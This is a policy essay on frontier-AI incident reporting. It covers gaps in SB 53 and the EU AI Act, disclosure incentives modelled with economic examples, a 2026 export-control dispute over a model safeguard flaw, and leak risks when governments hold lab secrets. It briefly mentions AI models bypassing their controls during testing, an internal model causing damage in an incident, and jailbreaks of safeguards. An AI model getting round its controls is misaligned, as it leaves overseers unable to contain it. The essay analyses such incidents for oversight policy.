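Many reporting duties start when a company releases a model. SB 53 requires developers to publish information about a new frontier model when they deploy it, and the federal 30-day review is also tied to release. But Arnold and Llerena expect the models a laboratory uses internally to be more capable than anything for sale, and sometimes to run with fewer safeguards.

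Suppose a laboratory starts using a powerful model for its own research in January and sells a smaller version in September. If the law required reporting only when a model is released, officials would learn about the smaller model in September and might never learn about the larger one.

The EU has a similar gap because its Act mainly covers models on the European market. LawAI thinks the Act applied to the Hugging Face incident most naturally because the incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on July 9, while the incident was under way. The report then also had to cover the internal model that had done most of the damage. If only the internal model had been involved, OpenAI could have argued that it had no duty to report to the AI Office.

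SB 53 requires large developers to send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are due "every three months or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. In the example above, a California official might hear about the research model by the spring. Legislators kept these summaries out of public view, which makes it easier for companies to be frank.

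SB 53 requires companies to send Cal OES, California's emergency services office, a summary of "any" assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, so a company that assesses those models less thoroughly has less to report. LawAI adds that nothing in the law authorises Cal OES to pass the summaries on, so the office could learn of a serious national security risk and have no clear authority to tell the federal government. The law's compute threshold can also make it unclear whether a model is covered. Public data do not confirm that the internal model in the Hugging Face case passed the threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

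Governor Gavin Newsom has ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law, including a new definition of a critical safety incident that covers loss of control. LawAI's proposals for these changes would require companies to report observable events, such as a model bypassing its controls or someone stealing unreleased weights, whether or not harm follows. The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's models, even those still in training. Quarterly risk reports would replace the summaries and would have to cover AI that automates AI research. If a risk turned out to be much higher than the last report indicated, the developer would have to tell Cal OES within 24 hours. The proposals would also let the state compel records and testimony.

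This would close most of the gaps, but it would also give Cal OES far more sensitive material than it now holds. Many of the new reports would describe trivial events, because models quite often get around some control during testing. Arnold and Llerena suggest a short notice at the time and a fuller report later, which would let engineers fix the problem first.

Federal law may replace some state rules. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the FRONTIER bill, which would combine federal incident reporting with independent audits and an emergency power, and would override state law in three specific areas. SB 53 already allows Cal OES to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of its own.

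### How aviation gets people to report

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when it was safe to descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the other airline.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew use it to report mistakes and near misses. The FAA pays for the system, but NASA runs it, because people were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA's analysts remove identifying details, send the reporter a receipt and put the anonymous account in a public database.

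In return the FAA offers limited immunity. It can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the pilot has had no violation in the previous five years;
- the pilot sent the report within ten days.

The system now gets around 100,000 reports a year and has received more than two million. Because people choose what to report, the reports cannot show how common a mistake is, but they are very useful for revealing kinds of mistake nobody had thought to ask about. Airlines must still notify investigators of accidents immediately. Aviation rules require reports of the few events that are hard to hide and protect people who volunteer reports of the many that are easy to hide.

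AI has very little of the second kind of reporting. Filing a report under the EU rules is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, but this gives companies much less protection than immunity would. LawAI suggests that the AI Office could go further by treating companies that report everything as acting in good faith. In October, Anthropic reported an incident that it probably had no legal duty to report, and received a public reprimand that used the word "fraudulent".

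The aviation reporting system would need changes to suit AI. Removing a pilot's name hides one person among hundreds of thousands, but only a handful of laboratories could have an unreleased model that applies for visas, so removing a laboratory's name might not hide it. Granting immunity to a company is also riskier than granting it to a pilot. Pilots have a strong reason to avoid the mistakes they report because they are on the plane, while a laboratory might save money by testing carelessly and then reporting the failures. Immunity could reasonably cover a first near miss but not a repeat of the same failure.

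It also matters who receives the reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and treats the choice between a regulator and a non-regulatory agency as one of the main design decisions. For AI, CAISI would be the closest equivalent to NASA, because it has technical staff and no power to punish. The White House has instead given the job of building the system to a senior official at the Pentagon, which is still fighting Anthropic in court.

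## Why do laboratories withhold or slant what they share?

A laboratory that reports an incident to a Pentagon official has to consider how else the Pentagon might use the report. Economists have modelled decisions about what to disclose since the early 1980s, usually with a company informing investors. In their models, the company can prove whatever it discloses, but it can also say nothing. In the figures below, a laboratory takes the place of the company and government officials take the place of investors. The figures are only illustrative, since nobody has measured how much laboratories hide.

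### When silence looks bad

Suppose each company has one test result, worth x to the company once officials see it. Across companies, x is spread evenly from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most reassuring result. Officials judge a silent company by the average result of all silent companies.

If disclosure costs nothing and officials know that a company has a result, they will learn what it is. Suppose results are spread evenly from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and every company below 0.5 says nothing. Officials then assume that a silent company's result is 0.25, the average for that group, so a company with a result of 0.4 does better by publishing it, as does every other silent company above 0.25. The companies still silent now average 0.125, so more of them publish, and this continues until only companies with the worst possible result stay silent. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a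 version of this argument in 1981. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) summarises two standard reasons why it fails in practice: disclosure may be costly, and outsiders may not know whether the company has anything to disclose.

The first reason is that disclosure can harm the laboratory, a problem Robert Verrecchia analysed for companies in general in 1983. The harm might be a delayed release or a hint to a competitor. Suppose laboratories' results are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a laboratory that discloses a result x loses c, leaving it with x − c. If it stays silent, it gets P, the officials' estimate of a silent laboratory's result. It discloses only if x − c is at least P, so silent laboratories have results below P + c, which average (P + c)/2. The officials' estimate has to match that average, so P = c, and laboratories hide every result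 below 2c. If c is 0.2, they hide 40 per cent of results. A laboratory with a result of exactly 0.4 would have 0.2 left after disclosing, the same as it gets by staying silent.

Ronald Dye analysed the second reason in 1985. Suppose disclosure is free, but half of all companies never ran the test and cannot prove it. Let t be the result below which the other half stay silent. Out of 100 companies, 50 have nothing to show, and officials can only value them at the overall average of 0.5. Another 50t are hiding results that average t/2. A company right at the threshold must do equally well either way, so the average for the whole silent group has to equal t:

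(50 × 0.5 + 50t × t/2) ÷ (50 + 50t) = t

This simplifies to t² + 2t − 1 = 0, so t is √2 − 1, or about 0.41. About 71 of the 100 companies say nothing, and 21 of those are hiding a result. Hiding works because an official who assumed that a given silent company had no result would usually be right.

*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) has an equation that allows for both obstacles. If the disclosure cost is 0.2 and half the companies have no result, the equation gives a threshold of about 0.63.

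Officials can reduce the second kind of hiding by finding out which tests a company has run, even if they don't see the results. If the share of companies with nothing to show fell from a half to a tenth, the threshold in Dye's model would drop from 0.41 to 0.24. Mulani and Whittlestone wanted training run reports to include a list of evaluations, which would have helped in this way unless companies responded by running fewer tests.

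These models assume that everyone agrees which results are good. But a high score at hacking worries a regulator and may impress a military buyer, so a laboratory could have reasons to understate it to the regulator and exaggerate it to the buyer. Companies also volunteer bad news more often than the simplest models predict. Bertomeu and colleagues found many negative surprises in earnings forecasts, which makes sense if disclosure costs vary between companies and outsiders cannot see them.

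### Warnings that rivals also hear

Competitors learn something from a safety warning even if it contains no technical details. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Mythos was too dangerous for general release, OpenAI and Google also learned that it had built such a model. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has proof of a danger and must decide whether to publish that proof. Defenders use the warning to protect themselves, but a rival uses it to estimate how far ahead the laboratory is and may speed up its own research. The most advanced laboratories have the most to lose from this, so they stay silent more often.

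Ding works through an example with invented figures. "Reward" here means everything a laboratory gains by reporting, including any government subsidy.

| | Modest reward, public warnings only | Larger reward, public warnings only | Modest reward, with a confidential channel as well |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advanced laboratories that report a danger | 18% | 33% | 31% |
| Other laboratories that report a danger | 28% | 50% | 33% |
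| Chance that a public warning makes the rival speed up | 61% | 100% | 8% |
| Change in the probability of an accident, in percentage points | −0.02 | +0.08 | −0.16 |

The larger reward produces many more warnings but makes an accident more likely, because the rival then always speeds up. Smaller subsidies, up to about half the size of the one in the first column, do reduce the risk in this example. The confidential channel works much better, even though the example assumes that it reaches fewer defenders. Advanced laboratories can use it to report a danger without alerting the rival. The rival draws the same conclusion from a public warning as before, but speeds up far less often. If it reacted more strongly, all the advanced laboratories would switch to the confidential channel, and the remaining public warnings would not be worth speeding up for.

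This is a good theoretical argument for private briefings and confidential testing, but it depends on the rival never learning of the reports. There is also little direct evidence that warnings speed up rivals. OpenAI expanded its cybersecurity access programme shortly after the Mythos announcement, but that programme had been running since February, and Ding says public records cannot establish whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. A better-documented case comes from mathematics, where OpenAI reported starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

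### Contracts, status and publicity

The government is also a customer, and the most damaging known dispute between a laboratory and the US government began over a contract. According to Herrera and Nolan, the Pentagon wanted to be able to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic insisted on its exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When the talks failed, the administration told federal agencies to stop using the models and labelled Anthropic "a supply chain risk", a designation it had never before applied to an American business. After that, the military could not use the models, and defence contractors could not use them in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic went to court.

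The dispute was about how the Pentagon could use Anthropic's models, and nobody accused the company of hiding a test result. Still, other laboratories could see what might happen to them if they disagreed with the Pentagon. A company that hopes to sell a model to the military has a reason to play down how often the model makes mistakes. No public evidence shows that any laboratory has done this.

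Cooperation can benefit companies in other ways. RUSI argues that giving the US government early access can give a company an advantage in procurement and keep competitors out, and that being named a trusted partner has commercial value. It also notes that OpenAI, Google and others kept largely quiet during Anthropic's dispute while seeking their own deals with the national security establishment. The Congressional Research Service expects companies that join the federal review to get closer security cooperation, but also to face more probing questions about their models' design, their training data and the results of attacks on their safeguards.

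A frightening claim can also be good advertising. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Anthropic's presentation of Mythos "fear-based marketing". Altman runs Anthropic's main competitor, so his remark is weak evidence of Anthropic's motives, but Anthropic did have a financial incentive to make Mythos sound dangerous. When the June dispute began, it had recently raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and had filed to list its shares. Investors might well pay more for a company whose product is too powerful to sell freely. But the warning had some basis, because UK AISI found in April tests that Mythos could do things no earlier model had managed. Anthropic said it limited the release to give defenders time to repair their software before attackers had a similar tool.

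David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a different motive in October 2025. He said the company was running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it exaggerated risks to obtain rules that would hurt its competitors. Anthropic does say that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process, and that the rules should apply equally to all frontier developers. Equal rules can still favour a large company, since a $5 million compliance bill would matter much less to Anthropic than to a start-up with 50 employees. But it would be difficult to tell this motive from sincere concern, because both would lead a company to ask for the same law. It is more useful to check whether outside testers can reproduce the danger the company describes.

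### The order of June 12

All these interests were involved when the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic three days after the launch of Fable 5. Researchers at Amazon found the disputed flaw in the model's safeguards and promptly told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then raised it on June 11 during a call with White House officials arranged to discuss something else. The officials encouraged him to speak to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Jassy added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models.

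It is less clear whether the government had asked for the test. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a *Politico* source who said officials had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon would not discuss it. At least five other companies called senior officials that Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios. Some officials were already alarmed. The *Washington Post* reported that the NSA had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out, partly because Anthropic had given Mythos to more organisations than the government had approved.

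The two sides describe Friday differently. An official told Axios the administration spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. Sacks wrote that officials asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the flaw or take the model down, and that Amodei refused. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to remove both models, and would not explain the threat. Both accounts could be true if the earlier conversations were about the flaw and nobody mentioned an order until the afternoon.

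The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Its ban on foreign nationals covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The ban applied even inside the United States, because American export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner as exporting it. By about 10 p.m. the company had shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer.

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, but by Tuesday the talks had ended without agreement. The company trained its new filter over the following days. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, in Anthropic's account, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The government let some American organisations have Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the remaining controls on June 30. According to DW, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote in a letter that he lifted the controls because Anthropic had agreed to look for and address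 security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. He added that the department could restore the restrictions if the company broke these promises or circumstances changed.

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and specialises in reporting software flaws, read Amazon's report during the dispute. In the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she called the order "misguided" and argued that the behaviour Amazon had found was useful to defenders and could not be removed without making the model perform worse. Her view calls for some caution because Anthropic chose to show her the report. But she also sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, and Anthropic's later tests with other companies' models also supported her argument.

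### Did the order punish candour?

Before launching Fable, Anthropic had told officials several times that the model was coming and had given US and British testers weeks to attack its safeguards. It also said publicly that somebody would probably find a way round them. An administration official then told Axios that other companies' models did not count as national security threats because they were less capable than Mythos. From another laboratory's point of view, showing the government a very capable model seemed to bring stricter treatment. Ben Murphy, of the Institute for Progress, warned that the order could discourage laboratories from being transparent with the government. In Verrecchia's model, raising the cost of disclosure from 0.1 to 0.3 would raise the share of hidden results from 20 to 60 per cent.

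However, it was Amazon's disclosures, not Anthropic's, that triggered the order, so the order most clearly discourages companies from reporting flaws in somebody else's model. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and its warning led to the withdrawal of Anthropic's best product. One Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues were joking that the company had "snitched". An investor that finds the next flaw may tell only the developer.

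The case can also be read as showing that the government needed more knowledge of its own. Officials learned of the flaw by chance and heard about its importance mainly from Amazon, which had found it, and Anthropic, which stood to lose from it. Yet it was easy to test the main factual question, whether less capable models could carry out the same attack. Eight such models later did so in Anthropic's tests. Other companies were already selling several of them, so a government team with the report and ordinary customer accounts could have made much the same comparison.

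Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, disputes that officials relied on Amazon's word. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he told a House committee in July, as S&P Global (2026) reported. He said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he said the job belonged to CAISI, elsewhere in the same department. Nobody has published an assessment from before the order. If CAISI wrote one, it would be useful to know how it fits with the centre's later praise for the original safeguards. Good safeguards can have a serious flaw, but the government should have explained why this one was serious when it took a product away from hundreds of millions of people.

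The government's lack of its own knowledge better explains what went wrong, because a quick independent test could have changed the decision, while more candour from Anthropic probably would not have. But other companies will also react to how severe the penalty was. Companies have not stopped talking to officials. Anthropic and OpenAI reported the encryption weaknesses that summer, and Anthropic disclosed the visa applications in October. These disclosures do not rule out a chilling effect, because the public would not see a result that a company kept to itself.

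Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the route set out in the June executive order. This may persuade more companies to submit their models, but it gives them much less reason to point out a weakness that the testers might miss.

### Making honesty cheaper

Legal protection is the most direct way to make reporting less risky for laboratories. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes safe harbours, under which a company that finds a violation through systematic checks, reports it promptly and corrects it can receive a smaller penalty or none. Serious violations and bad faith would not qualify. In June, a safe harbour might have allowed Anthropic itself to report the flaw Amazon found and given it a fixed period to repair it. A safe harbour would be of little use unless it covered export controls as well as fines, and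 it could not stop officials from acting if attackers were already using the flaw.

Competition law can also make companies cautious, since rivals that exchange information risk an accusation of collusion. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removed that risk for companies sharing information about cyber threats. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) discusses a draft exemption for companies that exchange information to prevent, investigate or reduce a "frontier model risk". The precedent is shaky, because Congress has repeatedly let the 2015 Act lapse, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026). An exemption would also not remove the fear of embarrassment. The same paper argues that voluntary systems will probably never get developers to share near misses that could hurt their reputation, so the law will have to require some disclosure.

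Independent tests can uncover results even when companies would rather say nothing. In the earlier example, disclosure costs 0.2 and companies hide the worst 40 per cent of results. Suppose government testers find half of these, and a company bears the same cost when they find a result as when it discloses one itself. Companies have no new reason to disclose, so they still withhold the worst 40 per cent, but only 20 per cent stay hidden. If a company also pays a penalty of 0.1 whenever testers find a result it concealed, companies withhold only the worst 20 per cent. Testers find half of those, which leaves 10 per cent hidden. A moderate penalty for concealment therefore helps most when testers are good at finding hidden results, and has no effect if they never find any.

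Companies may accept deeper tests if they have some say over what becomes public. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which considers placing independent evaluators inside a developer, compares several publication rules. Publishing nothing makes developers most willing to take part but puts no public pressure on them to fix what the evaluators find. Publishing only the fact, purpose and dates of a review lets the public know it happened but not what it found. For a fuller report, the developer could have a limited time to correct errors and request redactions, while the evaluators keep control of the text. In government testing, officials could receive the full findings even if the public got only the dates.

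Whistleblower channels help when a company's own account leaves something out. An engineer may know that a manager removed a bad result from the report to the government, which an outside tester would struggle to discover. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) recommends a ban on retaliation, modelled on the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 US financial reform law. It also recommends financial rewards, but suggests that smaller ones may be enough for people such as auditors, who already have strong reasons to report wrongdoing. It warns that introducing a very generous scheme all at once could lead companies to resist audits. Visas for foreign witnesses would matter more in AI than in many industries, because an engineer whose right to stay in the country depends on their employer risks much more by speaking up.

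An employee usually sees only part of the company's work and may misjudge a result, so the office would need technical staff who could check complaints. It would also need a lawful way to receive trade secrets. Even then, it would hear mostly about things that someone inside the company thought were wrong, and would be much less likely to hear about a capability that nobody had thought to test.

The last remedy is to separate the officials who learn about models from those who can punish developers, as aviation does by sending pilots' reports to NASA. At present, CAISI and the export control bureau both answer to the commerce secretary. Lutnick's letter of June 30 also tied Anthropic's duty to report malicious activity to a threat to restore the controls. A company that tells CAISI about a weakness has no public guarantee that the bureau will not use that information against it.

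Complete separation would be a mistake, because an agency that found a model helping attackers shut down a power grid must be able to tell someone with the power to stop it. The law could instead set a threshold of severity and forbid CAISI to pass on anything below it for enforcement. In June, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google began developing a severity scale for jailbreaks that could serve as a starting point. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would have scored very low on the first measure. Companies should not set the final threshold themselves, since they would benefit from a high one.

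This barrier would not have prevented the June order, because the warning went from Amazon to the Treasury without passing through CAISI. Officials who hear about a flaw from an outsider also need a rule requiring a technical check before they act, with an exception for attacks already under way.

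## How do secrets leak once a government holds them?

Rules about which officials may use a company's information do not stop anyone from stealing it. The Congressional Research Service warned in July 2026 that federal systems holding sensitive model details and data on cyber threats could attract attackers. So far, the public record contains no case of a laboratory's secrets leaking through a government testing programme.

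The record is too short to be very reassuring. UK AISI and CAISI have each tested unreleased models for a little over two years, so together they have roughly five years of experience. If each leaked once every five years on average, there would still be about a 37 per cent chance of no leaks so far. Leaks could also go unnoticed or unreported, since a spy who copied a jailbreak would keep quiet and an agency might classify the news. The lack of reports is better evidence against a conspicuous leak, such as a frontier model's weights appearing online, because thousands of people would notice.

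Agencies that now receive AI secrets have lost other valuable secrets. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the NSA. North Korean hackers built one of them into WannaCry, a malicious program that disrupted British hospitals in May 2017. Thieves could use a stolen file of working jailbreaks just as readily. In July 2025, hackers used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software to get into some systems at the NNSA, which tests Claude for nuclear risks. According to reports at the time, there was no sign that they took classified information.

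### Break-ins at four agencies

Regulators in other industries have held company secrets for much longer, and some of their breaches are well documented.

| Agency | What the intruders could reach | How long they had access | When companies heard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European Medicines Agency (EMA) | Vaccine makers' submissions and staff emails about them | About two weeks in late 2020 | By December 9, 2020 |
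| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Thousands of "test filings", some with unpublished earnings | May to October 2016 | September 2017 |
| CISA | Chemical plants' security plans and staff vetting details | January 23 to 26, 2024 | June 2024 |
| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bank regulator | Emails from more than 100 accounts, some about banks' finances | May 2023 to February 2025 | February 2025 in outline, April in more detail |

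Hackers breached the European Medicines Agency (EMA) while it was assessing the first Covid-19 vaccines. *Vaccine documents hacked at EU medicines agency* (Kemp and Hennop, 2020) reported that they took documents belonging to Pfizer and BioNTech, although nobody had breached the two companies' own systems. In January 2021 some of the material appeared online in altered form. The EMA found that individual emails were genuine, but that the hackers had combined messages from different people and added their own titles in a way that could undermine trust in vaccines. Sources close to the investigation blamed Russian and Chinese intelligence agencies, according to CCDCOE's *Pfizer/BioNTech vaccine data modification and leak (2020)*, an entry in a database of cyber incidents.

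Somebody could alter a stolen test report in the same way, changing a few numbers to make a safe model look dangerous or a dangerous one look safe. The EMA could point the public to its published assessment of each vaccine. CAISI has stopped publishing its assessments, so it would have to release a confidential report to prove that a leaked copy had been altered.

The vaccine makers carried on, because they could not sell in the EU without the agency's approval. *Cyberattack 'won't affect vaccine delivery timeline'* (Medical Xpress, 2020) quotes the EMA's head as promising that the attack would not delay the vaccines.

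The test filings stolen from the SEC were practice submissions, which companies send to check that the filing system will accept the real filing. Some contained real earnings results. Carrier Management (2019) reported that traders made more than $4.1 million by using about 157 earnings announcements from the system before they were published. The SEC (2019) charged a Ukrainian hacker, six traders and two organisations.

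AI test results could be worth money in the same way. Anthropic has filed to list its shares, and a trader who knew that officials were about to restrict its best model could bet against the shares. Such a secret might be worthless within a day, but a thief would need only a few minutes to trade on it.

After the SEC breach, SIFMA, the brokers' trade association, asked the regulator to delay a database of stock market trades it was building. Brokers would have to supply data for it, including sensitive client data, and SIFMA cited the breach as one reason for concern. The SEC refused, according to Financial Planning.

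CISA's chemical-security tool held submissions going back to 2007. Plants had told the agency which dangerous chemicals they stored, where their defences were weak and how they planned to improve them. They had also sent details of employees and visitors so officials could check them for terrorist links. CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* reports no evidence that the intruder took data or got beyond the compromised device. The agency had encrypted the data and kept the keys out of the intruder's reach.

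But Congress had let the chemical-security programme lapse in July 2023, and CISA was still storing the programme's secrets when the break-in happened six months later. A testing institute would build up a similar store unless it deleted each laboratory's documents when a test ended. Almost five months after the break-in, CISA (2024) asked the companies to warn, without compensation, the people whose details they had submitted, because CISA had never collected those people's addresses.

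### What the banks did

Microsoft alerted the OCC to suspicious activity in its email system in February 2025. In its first public notice, the OCC (2025) reported "a limited number of affected email accounts" and said there was no sign of any effect on the financial sector. By April it had found highly sensitive information about banks' finances in the emails, and its acting head admitted to "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies". Finextra puts the number of emails at more than 150,000.

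Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* that JPMorgan Chase and BNY then stopped sending information to the OCC electronically. Banks routinely give the OCC assessments of weaknesses in their own defences. Some also pass on the contents of National Security Letters, secret government demands for information that can identify the targets of terrorism or spying investigations. Several banks learned from the press how serious the breach was. Bank of America also paused some sharing, according to media reports cited by S&P Global. Citigroup, which was under tighter OCC supervision than its peers, did not.

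The OCC's examiners could still read documents at the banks' offices, and S&P Global mentions paper and flash drives as other options. The banks had therefore changed how they shared information without cutting off their regulator. Laboratories could similarly show testers confidential documents at the laboratories' own offices, although testing there has drawbacks.

But unlike a bank, which cannot refuse its regulator for long, a laboratory can leave its agreement with CAISI whenever it likes, so a breach on this scale could end the voluntary programme. Telling laboratories about a breach promptly and accurately would reduce that danger, since the banks were angry about the two months of partial information as well as the break-in.

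### Leaks from the laboratories' side

In April 2026, a small group in a private online forum got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced the model's limited release. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the group used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group kept using the model regularly, though reportedly not for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no sign that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's systems.

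The group could use Mythos but did not get its weights. The case is still the closest known comparison for a government programme, because an outside evaluator has much the same access as a government tester. The public learned of the incident from a journalist about two weeks later.

In a more serious theft, Google software engineer Linwei Ding took thousands of pages of confidential material about the chips and software that Google uses to train AI, while secretly involved with two Chinese technology companies. A federal jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets, which may deter others but could not make the information secret again.

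Laboratories also keep quiet about breaches. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the design of its technology from an employee forum. The company told its staff in April, but the public learned of the breach only when the *New York Times* reported it in July 2024.

Judging by known leaks, the laboratories and their contractors are clearly worse at keeping secrets than governments are. The comparison is a little unfair to the laboratories, because they have far more staff than the testing institutes and hold all of their own secrets, while governments receive only some of them. It makes more sense to compare the two sides separately for each kind of secret.

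I think the laboratory is the weaker point for weights and algorithmic secrets, because governments rarely hold either, while hundreds of a laboratory's engineers may need to work with both every day. The government is probably the better target for test findings. An institute may keep the jailbreaks and known weaknesses of several companies' models in one place, and a spy would otherwise have to break into each company to collect them.

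At the four agencies in the table, intruders got into email, filing systems and other ordinary software, not classified networks. An institute that ran its tests on an isolated network but discussed the results by ordinary email would be exposed in the same way as the OCC.

### Ten readers or two hundred

Every extra reader of a document is another person who might leak it, whether through carelessness, resentment or loyalty to somebody else. Suppose each reader has a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year. Nobody has measured this for AI testing, so the figure is only an assumption. The chance that a reader does not leak is 0.995, and the chance that none of n readers leaks is 0.995 multiplied by itself n times:

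chance of at least one leak = 1 − 0.995^n

This gives about 5 per cent with 10 readers and about 63 per cent with 200, even though each reader is just as trustworthy.

The formula assumes that readers leak independently of one another. Real leaks often cluster. At the OCC, intruders used an administrative account to read the mail of more than 100 people. For the same average risk per person, clustering lowers the chance of at least one leak in a year below 63 per cent, but each leak tends to be larger.

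A shared computer system also adds a risk that does not depend on the number of readers. Suppose hackers have a 2 per cent chance each year of breaking into the server that stores the document. The total risk rises from 4.9 to 6.8 per cent with 10 readers, but only from 63.3 to 64.0 per cent with 200. A more secure server would therefore reduce the risk noticeably only when few people read the document.

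Splitting a document reduces how much leaks, but not necessarily the chance that something does. Suppose an agency divides a report for 200 officials into four parts and sends each part to a different group of 50. Each part has a 22 per cent chance of leaking within a year, compared with 63 per cent for the undivided report. The chance that at least one part leaks is still 63 per cent, because there are still 200 readers, but the chance that all four leak is only about 0.2 per cent.

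That last figure depends heavily on the four parts leaking independently. If they are all on the same server, with its 2 per cent risk, the chance of losing all four rises to about 2.2 per cent. The agency would need to store the parts separately as well as send them to different people.

Splitting a secret works best when it is useful only as a whole, as with a training method that has several steps. It does little to protect a jailbreak that fits on one page. The agency could instead give the jailbreak only to the ten people who have to reproduce it, and tell the other 190 how serious it is and when the company expects to fix it.

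Delaying wider access can also reduce the risk of a leak. If 200 people have a working jailbreak for a month before the company fixes it, the chance of a leak in that time is about 8 per cent. Limiting it to 10 people until the fix lowers the chance to about 0.4 per cent, and the other 190 can read the details afterwards, when they are much less dangerous. However, some of those 190 may be running networks that need protection during that month, as the federal information officers were when they waited for a briefing on Mythos.

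### Quieter leaks to rivals

A competitor can also learn a secret through a shared tester, without any theft. Government institutes work with outside firms, as UK AISI did with SpecterOps on its Zero Energy range, and private testers such as METR and Irregular serve several developers. A tester who finds an unusual weakness in one company's unreleased model will naturally try the same attack on the next client's model. That may make the second model safer, but it also gives the second client a clue about the first company's model.

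Laboratories take this risk seriously. Scale AI, which prepares training data, worked for several competing developers until Meta bought 49 per cent of it in June 2025. Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave, and that Meta's rivals feared exposing their research priorities. Scale's contracts still required confidentiality, but a contract cannot stop a supplier's staff from noticing what a customer is trying to train its model to do.

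Governments can also reveal secrets through their purchasing. Suppose officials learn from a confidential test that one company's unreleased model can work unattended for 40 hours, and their agency then invites bids for a system that can do the same. Every bidder would learn that such a system probably exists. American procurement law bars officials from disclosing one company's bid to another before they award the contract, but it would be hard to show that the 40-hour requirement came from a secret test. Keeping testers and purchasing staff apart would help, although the purchasing staff would then know less about what they were buying.

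Government testers who later join a laboratory still remember what they learned, and conflict-of-interest rules can do little about that. They can pass on useful information without revealing anything that looks like a secret. If a tester knows that one company spent six months on a safeguard that failed, advising a new employer not to try it could save that employer the same six months. The first company would probably never find out.

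### Legal protections and their gaps

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authorisation. Offenders lose their jobs and face a fine, up to a year in prison, or both. In 1979 the Supreme Court ruled that companies cannot sue under the Act, although they can ask a court to review an agency's decision to release their information. The Act generally does not cover contractors, and it does not apply to hackers. Other laws punish theft, as they did in Ding's case, but only if investigators can identify and arrest the thief.

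Anyone can request US government records under the Freedom of Information Act. Its fourth exemption lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from others. Since a 2019 Supreme Court decision, the exemption has covered information that a company normally keeps private, at least when the government has promised to keep it private. A laboratory should therefore get that promise in writing before it shares any information.

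The exemption covers documents from a laboratory more clearly than it covers the government's own findings. If CAISI runs its own test, the score is arguably not information obtained from the company. Even then, CAISI could withhold details that would reveal what the company supplied, and classification or another exemption might cover the score itself. A cooperative research agreement also lets an agency keep some jointly produced results confidential for up to five years.

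A 2002 law gives stronger protection to information about the security of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals. To qualify, a company must voluntarily send the information to the Department of Homeland Security and ask for protection. Officials then may not release it under federal or state public-records laws, and nobody may use it directly against the company in a civil lawsuit unless the company consents. A warning that a model had found a flaw in power-grid software might well qualify, but a description of how the company trained the model probably would not. CISA is part of the department, but CAISI and the NSA are not, so the same warning could go without this protection if the company sent it only to the agencies that usually test its models.

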